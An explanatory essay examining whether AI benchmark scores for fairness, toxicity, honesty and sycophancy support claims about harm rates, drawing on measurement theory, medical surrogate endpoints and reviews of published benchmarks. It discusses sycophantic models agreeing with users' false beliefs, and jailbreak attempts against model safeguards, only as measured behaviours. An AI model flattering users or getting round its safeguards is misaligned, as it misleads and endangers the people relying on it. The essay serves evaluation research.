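# Do fairness, toxicity, honesty and sycophancy scores tell us how much harm an AI system does?

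## What the scores measure and what counts as harm

Developers and researchers test AI models for social and ethical qualities as well as skill. They run a model through a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and report a score for its fairness, toxicity, honesty or sycophancy (unwarranted agreement with the user, or flattery). Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to assume that a better score means less harm, although the score describes what the model produced in a test rather than what happened to people. Measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with quantifying things nobody can observe directly, has terms for describing this difference.

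A toxicity score can fall without any reduction in harm, because it can change when developers retrain the classifier that assigns it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) shows this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of roughly 100,000 sentence openings from the web that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them offensively. Perspective API, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023. The text was the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. (The paper puts the fall at 49 percent, though its own counts give 46.) When the researchers rescored old replies from models on a public toxicity benchmark, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place out of 37.

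In that case the instrument changed and the texts stayed the same. If the instrument stays the same and the chatbot does write half as many replies that the classifier flags, the company still needs to know how often ordinary users meet such replies, since the test openings may look nothing like what people type at home. It also needs to know which replies went away. If the chatbot has stopped the swearing that bothered nobody but still makes threats, its users are little better off. A harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use, such as per 10,000 conversations. It depends on exposure, which is how often people in real use meet the scored behaviour. What evidence would justify inferring a model's harm rate from its score?

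### What the four scores count

A toxicity score usually comes from a classifier that takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call a text toxic when its score passes a threshold, often 0.5. They then report the share of a model's replies above the threshold, or the chance that at least one of 25 replies to the same opening crosses it. Jigsaw, which runs the Perspective classifier, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a Perspective score reflects the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic. It doesn't measure severity or prevalence, so a score of 0.8 isn't twice as bad as 0.4. The researchers found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models.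 According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026.

A fairness score measures differences between groups of people. For a system that makes decisions, it typically compares how often each group gets favourable decisions or mistaken ones. For a language model, it may count how often the model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence without the stereotype.

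An honesty score is often the share of answers to a set of factual questions that graders mark as true. This is closer to accuracy than to honesty, because a model can be wrong without lying. Some tests therefore first establish what a model answers without pressure, then count how often it asserts the opposite under pressure. Names are a poor guide to what a score measures. HONEST, a measure described in *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content.

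Sycophancy scores usually measure how often a model sides with a user's mistaken opinion over the correct answer, or how often it abandons a right answer when the user objects. Others measure how much more the model praises users, or approves of their conduct, than impartial human judges would.

### From attribute to harm

All four scores measure attributes, which are observable properties of a model or its output. To relate attributes to harm, Rismani and colleagues sort 791 published measures using terms from system safety engineering, which treats accidents as products of whole systems, including people and organisations. A component can be the training data, the model, its output or the exchange between output and user. Each component has attributes, and a measure puts a number on an attribute. A criterion is the threshold that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones. When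 an attribute is outside its safe bounds, the system is in a hazardous state, in which harm is possible but not certain. The paper adopts a definition of harm as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world".

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The component is the model's output, and the attribute is how approvals are distributed across groups of applicants. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares the groups' approval rates. If the model approves 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women (invented figures), the ratio is 0.7. This is below the criterion of 0.8 set by a familiar rule of thumb, so the uneven distribution of approvals is a hazard. The harm occurs when a particular woman who should have had a loan is refused and can't open the shop she had planned.

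Everything up to the hazard can be found in the bank's own records of the model's decisions. The last step needs facts from elsewhere, such as whether she would have repaid, whether a loan officer overruled the model, and whether another bank lent her the money the following week. The ratio can improve while harm stays the same or grows. The bank could bring it to 1 by refusing more men, without lending to any more women, or by approving women for loans that will ruin them.

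The same unequal output might deny people loans or reinforce a stereotype about them. Where a measure could indicate several harms, Rismani and colleagues assigned it the one its inventors had in mind. That is a sensible way to sort a literature, but it means that the harm assigned to a measure may be based on its inventors' concerns rather than on observation.

The problem with toxicity scores starts earlier, with the criterion. The 0.5 threshold sorts texts into two groups, but it would be a safe bound only if someone showed that readers fare acceptably on one side of it and badly on the other. Hartmann and colleagues note that published guidance on thresholds held only for particular collections of text and particular tasks, and that researchers chose a threshold study by study, often without reporting it. A score within bounds would not rule out harm either, because in system safety,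 harm can arise from the way components interact even when each works as intended.

### Five types of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms they found into five categories.

Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a degrading or false view of a social group, for example when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a mortgage, welfare benefits or a kidney transplant. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some people because of who they are. One study in the review found that speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and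 0.19 for white speakers. Some users described changing the way they talk so that the system would recognize their speech.

Interpersonal harm is damage to relations between people, or to a person's privacy, health or control over their own life. In one of the review's examples, a woman's controlling former partner kept appearing wherever she went. Later, her car's air conditioning switched off while she was driving, and customer support found that a second person was connected to the car through its app. Social system harm is damage on a larger scale, to public knowledge, politics, culture, the economy or the environment. One example is the use of automated accounts to fake a popular consensus and sway a vote.

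The idea of a harm rate fits some of these types better than others. Mortgage refusals can be counted per thousand applications because each is a separate event. Shelby and colleagues observe that social system harms often build up downstream and need not arise from any single incident, so "harms per 10,000 conversations" may have no clear meaning for them. A single incident can also involve several types of harm, and so can the failures that the four scores measure. For example, a false answer might cost one reader money and, if repeated to millions, degrade public knowledge. Shelby and colleagues also note that harm frequently motivates machine-learning papers but is less often what they study, so a paper motivated by harm may measure only text.

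### Reliability and validity

Honesty and fairness are what social scientists call constructs, abstract qualities that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought the social-science tests for such inferences to computer science. These tests check whether a measurement is repeatable (reliability) and whether it supports the meaning people give it (construct validity).

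A school arithmetic test illustrates both. Suppose the test consists entirely of word problems, and a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly takes it twice in two weeks, with no lessons in between. She scores 55 both times, so the test is reliable, at least for her. Jacobs and Wallach describe an unreliable measure, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that gave an experienced New York City teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Perspective's two ratings of the same openings also look unreliable, unless what people find toxic changed that much in under three years.

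Reliable is not the same as right. Write each of the pupil's scores as

*xₙ = t + eₙ*

where *t* is her true ability in arithmetic and *eₙ* is the error on the *n*th sitting. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many sittings settles on *t*. But if slow reading costs her 15 marks every time, the mean settles on *t* − 15, and further sittings only make the wrong figure more exact. Errors of this kind do most damage in comparisons. On dating websites, to take an example from Jacobs and Wallach, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so the profiles exaggerate the difference between the sexes however many of them one averages.

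Validity is a matter of degree, and there are several kinds of evidence for it. The least demanding is face validity, which means that the results look plausible to a sensible person. An arithmetic test has content validity to the extent that it covers all of arithmetic and nothing else. The examiner must define "good at arithmetic" (as speed, for example, or as choosing the right operation), include fractions as well as addition, avoid testing reading, and combine the marks in a way that matches how the skills fit together. The word-problem test falls short because it also tests reading.

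Two more kinds of validity depend on comparison with other measurements. An arithmetic test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of an established arithmetic test, and discriminant validity if its results can be distinguished from measures of something else. If pupils' arithmetic marks matched their reading marks almost perfectly, their teacher would have reason to suspect that her arithmetic test was measuring reading. Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is valid, because both may have the same fault. Two arithmetic exams made of word problems will agree closely, but both also test reading.

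Scores have hypothesis validity if they bear out what people already have good reason to believe, for instance that pupils do better after an extra year of lessons. They have predictive validity if they predict something outside the test, such as whether a pupil can give correct change in a shop. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If the school sorts pupils into classes by this test, the slow reader is put in the bottom arithmetic class and learns less arithmetic, so the test helps cause the weakness that the score indicated. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds external validity to this list, which is whether the result holds in other settings. For example, a pupil who calculates well in a silent classroom may make mistakes behind a busy shop counter.

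Predictive validity comes closest to the question about harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American health care in which software chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, which it used as a proxy for need. The predictions had seemed reasonable until Obermeyer and colleagues compared them with the patients' actual health, which the software had not used. Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy, because people with less access to care have lower medical costs for the same illness.

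A score with predictive validity does not necessarily forecast harm, however. It can predict almost anything related to the construct, including something that comes before the scored behaviour. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the example of measuring how much of a model's output demeans social groups. To test predictive validity, they suggest checking whether the scores predict which of the users' requests mentioned those groups. That is a reasonable check on the instrument, but a score could pass it without anyone having found out whether a single reader was distressed. Their check for hypothesis validity gets closer to the effect on readers, since it tests whether the scores fit the known pattern that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints.

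Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A count of a model's harmful replies to a set of medical questions is fairly direct evidence of how it answers those questions. To claim that the model is ready for patients, one also has to show that the questions cover the ways its advice could go wrong. A claim about how many patients it will injure needs evidence about the patients.

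## When a score supports a claim about harm rates

Measurement theorists disagree about whether evidence about what happens to the patients bears on a test's validity. Some think validity concerns only whether the test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. Others extend it to every conclusion that people draw from a score. Anyone who reads that a benchmark is valid needs to know which sense the writer means.

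### Two accounts of validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury rise. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument and holds that validity doesn't come in degrees. A test either responds to the attribute or it doesn't, though researchers can be more or less confident that it does.

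Borsboom mainly argues against treating a high correlation as proof of measurement. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the electrical discharge and how far away it is. But a microphone that records the thunder doesn't measure the lightning's brightness, because that brightness has no effect on the sound.

The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a judgement about what people conclude from scores and what they do as a result, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls it a matter of degree. He also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but only when they come from a flaw in the test, as when the word problems harmed the slow reader. He treats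 unwelcome results from an accurate test as a problem of social policy. The American professional standards for testing also tie validity to interpretations and uses, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends their definition as progress after a century of disagreement.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure of writing down every step from the score to the decision and then testing the most doubtful ones. In Kane's example, a college gives new students an algebra test and sends those below a cut-off to a remedial course instead of calculus. The college has to assume that another day and another marker would have given much the same result, that students who can answer separate multiple-choice questions can also use algebra inside a calculus problem, and that the remedial course works. If the course teaches nothing, the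 placement scheme fails even if the test measures algebra perfectly. Kane expected most of the trouble to come from unstated assumptions like the one about the remedial course, and warned that without a written argument researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

Suppose a company announces that its new model will do less harm because its sycophancy score has fallen. At best, the benchmark measures something that later causes harm. By Borsboom's standard, it is valid if models have a tendency to give way to users and that tendency causes the score, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It can't measure harm itself by that standard, because harms that happen after release can't cause a score recorded before it. Nor can it measure the model's propensity to do harm. That propensity exists on the day of the test, but it depends on who will use the model and what for, and a test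 without users can't respond to differences in either.

By Messick's and Kane's standard, the company's announcement itself needs validating, with evidence for each step from the score to the injured user. The two accounts use the word "valid" differently, but a claim about harm requires the same work under both. Cizek would divide that work in two. He argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether it suits a given use are different concerns that need different methods.

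The argument from a score to a harm rate can fail before it gets to harm to users. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of about 400 requests for harmful material, and split the usual reading of its score into data, claim and warrant. The data are the model's passes and failures on each request. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is that a single tendency to refuse lies behind all the answers. Results from 81 AI models did not support the warrant, because statistical models with several tendencies predicted the answers much better than those with one. Someone worried about help with cyberattacks therefore learns little from a total that also counts requests for copyrighted text.

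### Harm as a sum over situations

Kane's advice to write down the steps is easy to follow for harm rates. The uses of a model fall into situations, such as asking about a drug dose or settling a bet about a film. For each situation *s*, multiply the factors that lead to harm, then add up the situations:

*H = N × Σₛ (pₛ × bₛ × aₛ × hₛ × vₛ)*

Here *H* is the expected harm, *N* is the number of uses, and *pₛ* is the share of uses in situation *s*. In that situation, *bₛ* is the chance that the model shows the scored behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief. The chance that the person acts on it is *aₛ*, the chance that acting leads to harm is *hₛ*, and the severity of the harm is *vₛ*. Setting every *v* to 1 counts harms without weighing them by severity, and also setting *N* to 10,000 gives the harm rate per 10,000 uses. An insult hurts without anyone acting on it, so *a* is 1 for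 insults.

If someone would have taken the wrong dose anyway, the model did not cause the harm. The product *a × h* therefore has to represent the risk that the reply adds.

A benchmark estimates only *b*, and does so on its own prompts. If a share *qₛ* of those prompts belongs to situation *s*, the score is

*S = Σₛ (qₛ × b′ₛ)*

where *b′ₛ* is how often the model shows the behaviour in the test. This can differ from the real rate, for instance if a model handles one clean question well but gives way after an hour of argument. The mix of prompts can differ from the mix of real uses. The other factors, *a*, *h* and *v*, don't appear in the score at all. They depend partly on the model too, because the wording of a reply affects whether people believe it.

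### From "less harm" to a number

The weakest claim that two scores might support is that model B does less harm than model A. If both models have the same users asking the same things, a lower score for B guarantees less harm if B misbehaves less often than A in at least one situation where misbehaviour can hurt someone, and no more often in any other. Each instance of misbehaviour must also do no more damage from B than from A.

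An average score can improve even when the condition on behaviour fails. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about film trivia and half are about drug doses (the figures here are invented). Model A gets 30 percent of the trivia questions and 10 percent of the dose questions wrong, so its overall error rate is 20 percent. Model B gets 5 percent of the trivia questions and 15 percent of the dose questions wrong, so its overall error rate is 10 percent. If Model B replaces Model A, the overall error rate halves, but users get 50 percent more wrong doses.

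The condition on damage can fail even in a single situation. In another invented example, 500 of 10,000 conversations are at risk because the user holds a mistaken belief that will hurt them if they act on it. Model A wrongly agrees in 20 percent of the 500, or 100 conversations, and 10 percent of those users act on its answer, so 10 are harmed. Model B wrongly agrees in 10 percent, or 50 conversations, but its answers are more persuasive and 30 percent of those users act on them, so 15 are harmed.

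| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 500 | 500 |
| Model wrongly agrees | 20% (100) | 10% (50) |
| User acts on it | 10% | 30% |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 10 | 15 |

B has half the sycophancy rate and 1.5 times the harm rate. Because B wrongly agrees half as often, it does less harm only if its users are less than twice as likely as A's to act on what it tells them. A sycophancy benchmark doesn't measure this, because it covers only the model's replies and not what users do afterward. Total harm also depends on *N*, the number of conversations. If people return more often to a model that flatters them, as experiments on users suggest, total harm can grow while the rate per conversation stays the same.

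To claim that B does half as much harm, the company needs more than a correct ranking of the two models. It doesn't have to know how dangerous each instance is, because any factor that is the same for both models and all situations cancels out of the ratio. If the behaviour has halved in every situation where it can do harm, a halved score implies halved harm. If the reduction varies between situations, the benchmark has to give each situation a share of prompts proportional to *pₛ × aₛ × hₛ × vₛ*, so that most prompts come from common and dangerous situations. To choose those shares, its designers would already need to know a good deal about how harm arises.

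Comparing scores as a ratio also requires that a score of zero mean a rate of zero. Suppose the real rates of a behaviour are 20 percent for system A and 10 percent for system B, but the program that judges the replies wrongly adds 10 percentage points to each. The scores become 30 and 20 percent. B still scores 10 points lower, but its rate appears to be a third lower than A's instead of half.

Judges of this kind do vary a lot. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a language model to judge six models' answers to HarmBench under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. For copyright requests, the share of answers rated harmful varied by up to 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording. The order of the six models changed much less. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged 0.89,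 so two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. Most reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking. These scores were therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring the size of the differences between them, and least reliable for measuring how often each model misbehaved.

The strongest claim states an actual rate, such as 10 harms per 10,000 conversations. No factors cancel in this case, so someone has to estimate every factor in every situation that matters, and the errors multiply. If the estimates of the five factors inside the sum could each be off by 2x, their product could be off by 32x.

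### Weighting failure rates by what people ask

One of the missing factors is fairly easy to estimate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose to multiply a model's failure rate in each category of request by the share of real requests in that category:

*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence*

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The worked example uses the model Claude 3 Haiku. Two of the example's four results don't follow from the formula. The last three columns of the table below give frequencies per 100,000 requests.

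| Category | Refusal rate, as printed | Prevalence | Result, as printed | Recomputed from printed rate | Recomputed from appendix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

With the printed refusal rates, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The paper's appendix lists the same model's refusal rates as 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, so the two rows evidently have their refusal rates and results swapped in the main table. Anyone using the printed table to set priorities would conclude that violence is the most frequent category by a factor of nearly ten, when the most frequent category after the correction is sexual content.

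The method still works despite the error, and it accounts for how often people make each kind of request, which an unweighted score can't. Weighting by prevalence can change how models rank on their totals, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve the ranking within each category. Based on the refusal rates in the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 85 percent of requests on a plain average of the four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83 percent. But when the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus lets through about 2,000 requests per 100,000, compared with about 1,370 for Llama, because Opus did worse on sexual content, which people ask for far more often than the other categories.

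The product is still a measure of exposure. It estimates how often a request in the category will get something other than a refusal, assuming the model responds to real requests as it does to the benchmark's. This includes ambiguous answers, which AIR 2024 scores separately from refusals. The product doesn't distinguish an adult who asked for an erotic story and enjoyed it from a teenager who asked how to hurt himself. It gives the *p × b* part of the sum and leaves out *a*, *h* and *v*.

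Yu and colleagues try to combine a benchmark score with the other figures needed to estimate harm in an example about copyright. They imagine a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply this by 1 percent, the share of real queries that use known tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and by 0.6 percent, GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests under such tricks. They then multiply by a 0.2 percent chance that a failure leads to legal action and by a typical award of $31,591. Working in powers of ten, they get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year. The unrounded figures give about $14,000.

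Some of these factors are proxies. The 0.2 percent is the number of American copyright suits divided by the number of takedown notices, although a chatbot's reply to one user may be far less likely to reach a lawyer than a pirated film. The 1 percent covers attempts to misuse a model for any purpose, because no figure exists for copyright alone. The $31,591 is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the rare enormous awards. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost rises to nearly $180,000. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. It shows that comparing two models on the same platform is much easier than estimating the expected cost of one, because all these doubtful factors would cancel as long as they didn't depend on the model.

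A calculation in the same paper shows why we should treat total harm and harm rates separately. The researchers tested models on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave replies below a "good" standard 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers then weighted the shortfall in the replies by severity and by an estimate of how many teenagers use each service. The resulting monthly burden was about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, which had a platform share of 59 percent, compared with 3 percent for claude-sonnet-5. But because gpt-5.6-sol had about 20 times the use, its burden per conversation was roughly 30 percent lower. Yu and colleagues add that their burden figure doesn't estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

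Dobbe, a researcher whom Yu and colleagues cite, makes a more basic objection to all such multiplication, arguing that it suits parts that fail at random, whereas AI failures come from interactions between people, organisations and software. Yu and colleagues answer that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers there still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. That is a fair defence of rough comparisons, but it doesn't justify the calculation for harms that compound. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, doubling the failure rate on extremist requests might far more than double the harm, because extremism spreads between people, while the calculation treats every conversation as separate.

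### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. Waiting to see which patients in a trial die can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This is called a surrogate endpoint, and it can be badly misleading. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died.

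In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate could safely replace the real outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, explains that Prentice wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. The surrogate must therefore predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must produce an effect on the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome, so that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the outcome.

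To apply this to AI, let the treatment be the replacement of model A by model B, the surrogate the scored behaviour and the outcome harm. The demanding condition becomes

*Pr(harm | behaviour, model) = Pr(harm | behaviour)*

When a model wrongly agrees with a user, the risk to the user must be the same whichever model it is. The invented models don't meet this condition, since the risk is 10 percent with A and 30 percent with B. In CAST, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats as intended but also affected the heart in other ways the count of irregular beats didn't capture.

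Few surrogates could meet the condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial reports, says the criteria remain important as concepts but have limited practical use. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a surrogate can satisfy them even without a causal link between the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, because a common cause may influence both. In the worst case, the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

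A later approach, which the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline also describes, is explicitly causal and requires that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate. Suppose the 50 conversations in which model B wrongly agrees are among the 100 in which A does. In those 50, switching from A to B leaves the scored behaviour unchanged, yet the expected number of harms rises from 5 to 15. Something other than that behaviour must cause the increase, and in this example it is persuasiveness. A developer could look for such effects by showing people equally wrong replies from both models and comparing what they do.

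### Correlation across models and within conversations

Models with worse scores may have higher harm rates, and a single model's conversations may end in harm more often when it misbehaves. Neither correlation implies the other, and neither shows that the behaviour causes harm.

Sycophancy scores can correlate with harm even if sycophancy doesn't cause it. Careful companies might train sycophancy out of their models and also employ people to help users in crisis. Their models would score better and their users would come to less harm, even if the staff were responsible for the whole reduction. In that case, a company that copied only the training would not reduce harm. Users can also create the correlation within a single model's conversations. A man with a delusion may press the model harder until it agrees with him, and he may be more likely to come to harm whatever it answers. Conversely,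 a harmful behaviour may show no correlation with harm across models if the most sycophantic model mainly serves professionals who check its answers.

How much this matters depends on the use of the score. A regulator deciding which products to inspect first can rely on a correlation across models, as long as the conditions that produce it persist. A developer training a model to improve its score needs evidence that the behaviour the score measures causes harm. In Borsboom's storm example, loud thunder reliably indicates strong lightning, but muffling the thunder would not weaken the lightning.

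Even a correlation across models takes many models to establish. Suppose that scores and harm rates have a correlation of *r* = 0.6 across 10 models, which sounds impressive. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert *r* to

*z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))*

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent models. Here *z* is 0.693 and the standard error is 0.378, so the 95 percent interval for *z* runs from −0.048 to 1.434. Converted back, the interval for *r* runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. The data fit both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. With 100 independent models, the interval would shrink to between 0.46 and 0.71.

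Independent models are hard to find. Of the 81 that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from the same developer are often built using the same data, methods and earlier models. If the 81 models provided only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval around 0.6 would run from 0.13 to 0.85.

The models also have to differ on the score. Borsboom points out that when rods are all the same length, a metre stick's readings have zero correlation with their true lengths, even though every reading is correct. Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. On three of the four sets of harmful requests that Stewart and colleagues considered, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent, and almost every model passed almost every item. A weak correlation between such scores and harm would be little evidence about whether refusals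 protect people.

Harm rates are uncertain too, because harms are rare. The invented models A and B cause 10 and 15 harms per 10,000 conversations, but a difference of five could easily be chance in a sample of 10,000 conversations with each model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would have to follow nearly 80,000 conversations with each model and find out what happened to every user.

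## Reviews of published measures and benchmarks

It is expensive to follow tens of thousands of conversations to find out who gets hurt, and researchers who publish a new measure rarely attempt anything like it. Rismani and colleagues examined 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 papers. They found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or its output, to a harm that users experienced. Two other reviews, one of 445 language-model benchmarks and one of 210 safety benchmarks, recorded how designers built their tests and what evidence they offered for them.

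### How the reviewers chose and coded their samples

Rismani and colleagues searched two databases of computing research for papers that proposed a way to measure one of 11 ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy or trust. They stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so their review doesn't cover later experiments. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and settled their differences. The lead author then coded most of the rest, so the sorting of measures into hazards and harms depends heavily on one person's judgment. This is less likely to have affected the finding that no paper traced a measurement to a harm, because a study that tracked users and recorded an injury would be hard to overlook.

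*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It is a different paper from Rismani's, despite the shared title. A keyword search cut an initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Most of these benchmarks test skills such as reasoning or writing code. Only 8.1 percent, about 36 benchmarks, concern alignment, the category closest to fairness, toxicity, honesty and sycophancy.

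Yu and colleagues collected safety benchmarks from conferences and a preprint library. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. The team kept coding until further reading stopped revealing new patterns, which happened at about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find out what kinds of flaw exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the percentages represent the whole field, and Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends".

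| Review | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues (791 measures) | Assess the model | 57.3% |
| | Assess the output | 42.6% |
| | Assess the exchange between user and output | 25.4% |
| | State a criterion for interpreting the result | 26.9% |
| Bean and colleagues (445 benchmarks) | Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| | Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
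| | Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Yu and colleagues (210 benchmarks) | Test only predefined, known risks | 81% |
| | Rely mainly on pass-fail rates | 79% |
| | Use isolated, single-turn prompts | 68% |
| | Grade the severity of harm | 17% (36) |
| | Grade severity and justify the grades | 7% (14) |

### How far the measures are from harm

A measure could count under both model and output, so it is a coincidence that the two shares add up to almost 100 percent. Measures that examine the exchange between user and output come closest to measuring harm. Some of them record how often people follow a system's suggestions, which is close to the chance that a user acts on a bad reply. Fairness has more measures than any other principle, but few are of this kind, and 87.5 percent assess the model or its output. By contrast, 96.4 percent of trust measures assess the exchange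 with users.

About 17 percent of the measures record people's perceptions, such as whether they felt in control or respected. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to say which harms these measures indicate. A user may report feeling well treated by a chatbot even if its flattery led them to make a bad decision.

Bean and colleagues' figures concern an earlier step in the argument, whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Of the benchmarks that defined their concept, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, as alignment benchmarks often do with terms like "harmlessness". Only about 41 percent of the whole sample therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Bean and colleagues also set a low bar for evidence of validity, which designers could meet by arguing that their questions captured what users want better than earlier ones had.

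One question in the review is more relevant to harm than the others: whether the designers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing a model's exam answers with its usefulness to practising doctors. The paper reports that 31.2 percent did, but its appendix lists only 23 benchmarks with such a comparison, about 5 percent of the sample. The higher figure apparently includes another 119 that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves.

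Some of these percentages are unreliable because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and they agreed only 54 percent of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured. Two people answering at random, each saying yes 78 percent of the time, would agree about 66 percent of the time. The reviewers also agreed 54 percent of the time on whether the designers had assessed their benchmark's validity, although that question had three possible answers, which makes agreement by chance less likely. They agreed much more often on plain facts, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available (95 percent). We can safely conclude that definitions and validity evidence are often weak, but we can't treat 53.4 percent as the exact share of benchmarks with validity evidence.

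Without statistics on uncertainty, readers may mistake chance variation for an improvement in a model. Suppose a company reports that its model's rate of harmful replies fell from 12 to 10 percent on a benchmark of 400 prompts. If the two results are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 6 percentage points, so the new model may be no better. Yu and colleagues found that 94 percent of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

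Yu and colleagues also show that a typical safety score leaves out how severe each failure is. A pass-fail rate counts an insult and instructions for suicide as one failure each. Of the 36 benchmarks that do grade severity, 22 have no principled basis for the grades. They rely on the designers' judgement or a language model, or give no rationale. Their review includes three well-known tests: RealToxicityPrompts, the fairness benchmark BBQ, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. All three use fixed, single-turn prompts to test known risks, and none has a justified severity scale.

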